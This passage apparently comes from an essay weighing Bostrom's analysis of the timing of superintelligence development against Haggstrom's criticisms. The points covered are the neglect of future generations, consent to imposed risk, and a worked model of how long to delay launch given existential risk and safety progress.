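Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work because, he says, the whole problem is too complex for one paper. He doesn't claim that only existing people matter. In the forum version, he explains that he had planned to include the analysis of future generations but dropped it to keep the text from growing even longer, and that it "might never get done". He told commenters that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which ethical theories share influence over a decision.

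In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today", which he considers very uncharacteristic of someone whose earlier work helped found longtermism. He thinks the paper's stated scope lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers may take from it, by saying that they merely follow from one ethical perspective. In his view, Bostrom is responsible both for what he chooses to publish now and for what he postpones to a future that misaligned AI might prevent.

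Bostrom states his scope in both the title and the abstract. But his conclusion, without qualification, compares developing superintelligence to surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The comparison suits a patient whose death would end only one life. Developing superintelligence could also prevent all later human lives, while refusing to develop it would not.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he gives no survey evidence. Bostrom replied to a similar objection from Kulveit that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice no matter who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a cutoff based on average welfare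 can't show that anyone is entitled to impose the risk on people who refuse it.

Leaving out future people has its largest effect on the choice of launch date. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. Delay harms people now alive because many will die before the launch, but people born after the launch lose nothing from it.

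If humanity would last another 4,040 years and AI would double the value of every year after its launch, a society that must decide now or never should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, whether or not it counts future people. The answer changes if society can wait, the initial risk is 20%, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each year of waiting gives up one year's improvement but lowers the chance of losing roughly 4,000 years of doubled value. A planner who counts everyone equally would wait about 49 years, until the risk had fallen to about 0.12% (calculated here). With the same initial risk and safety progress, Bostrom's planner, who counts only people now alive, would wait seven years before launching AI that halves the death rate.
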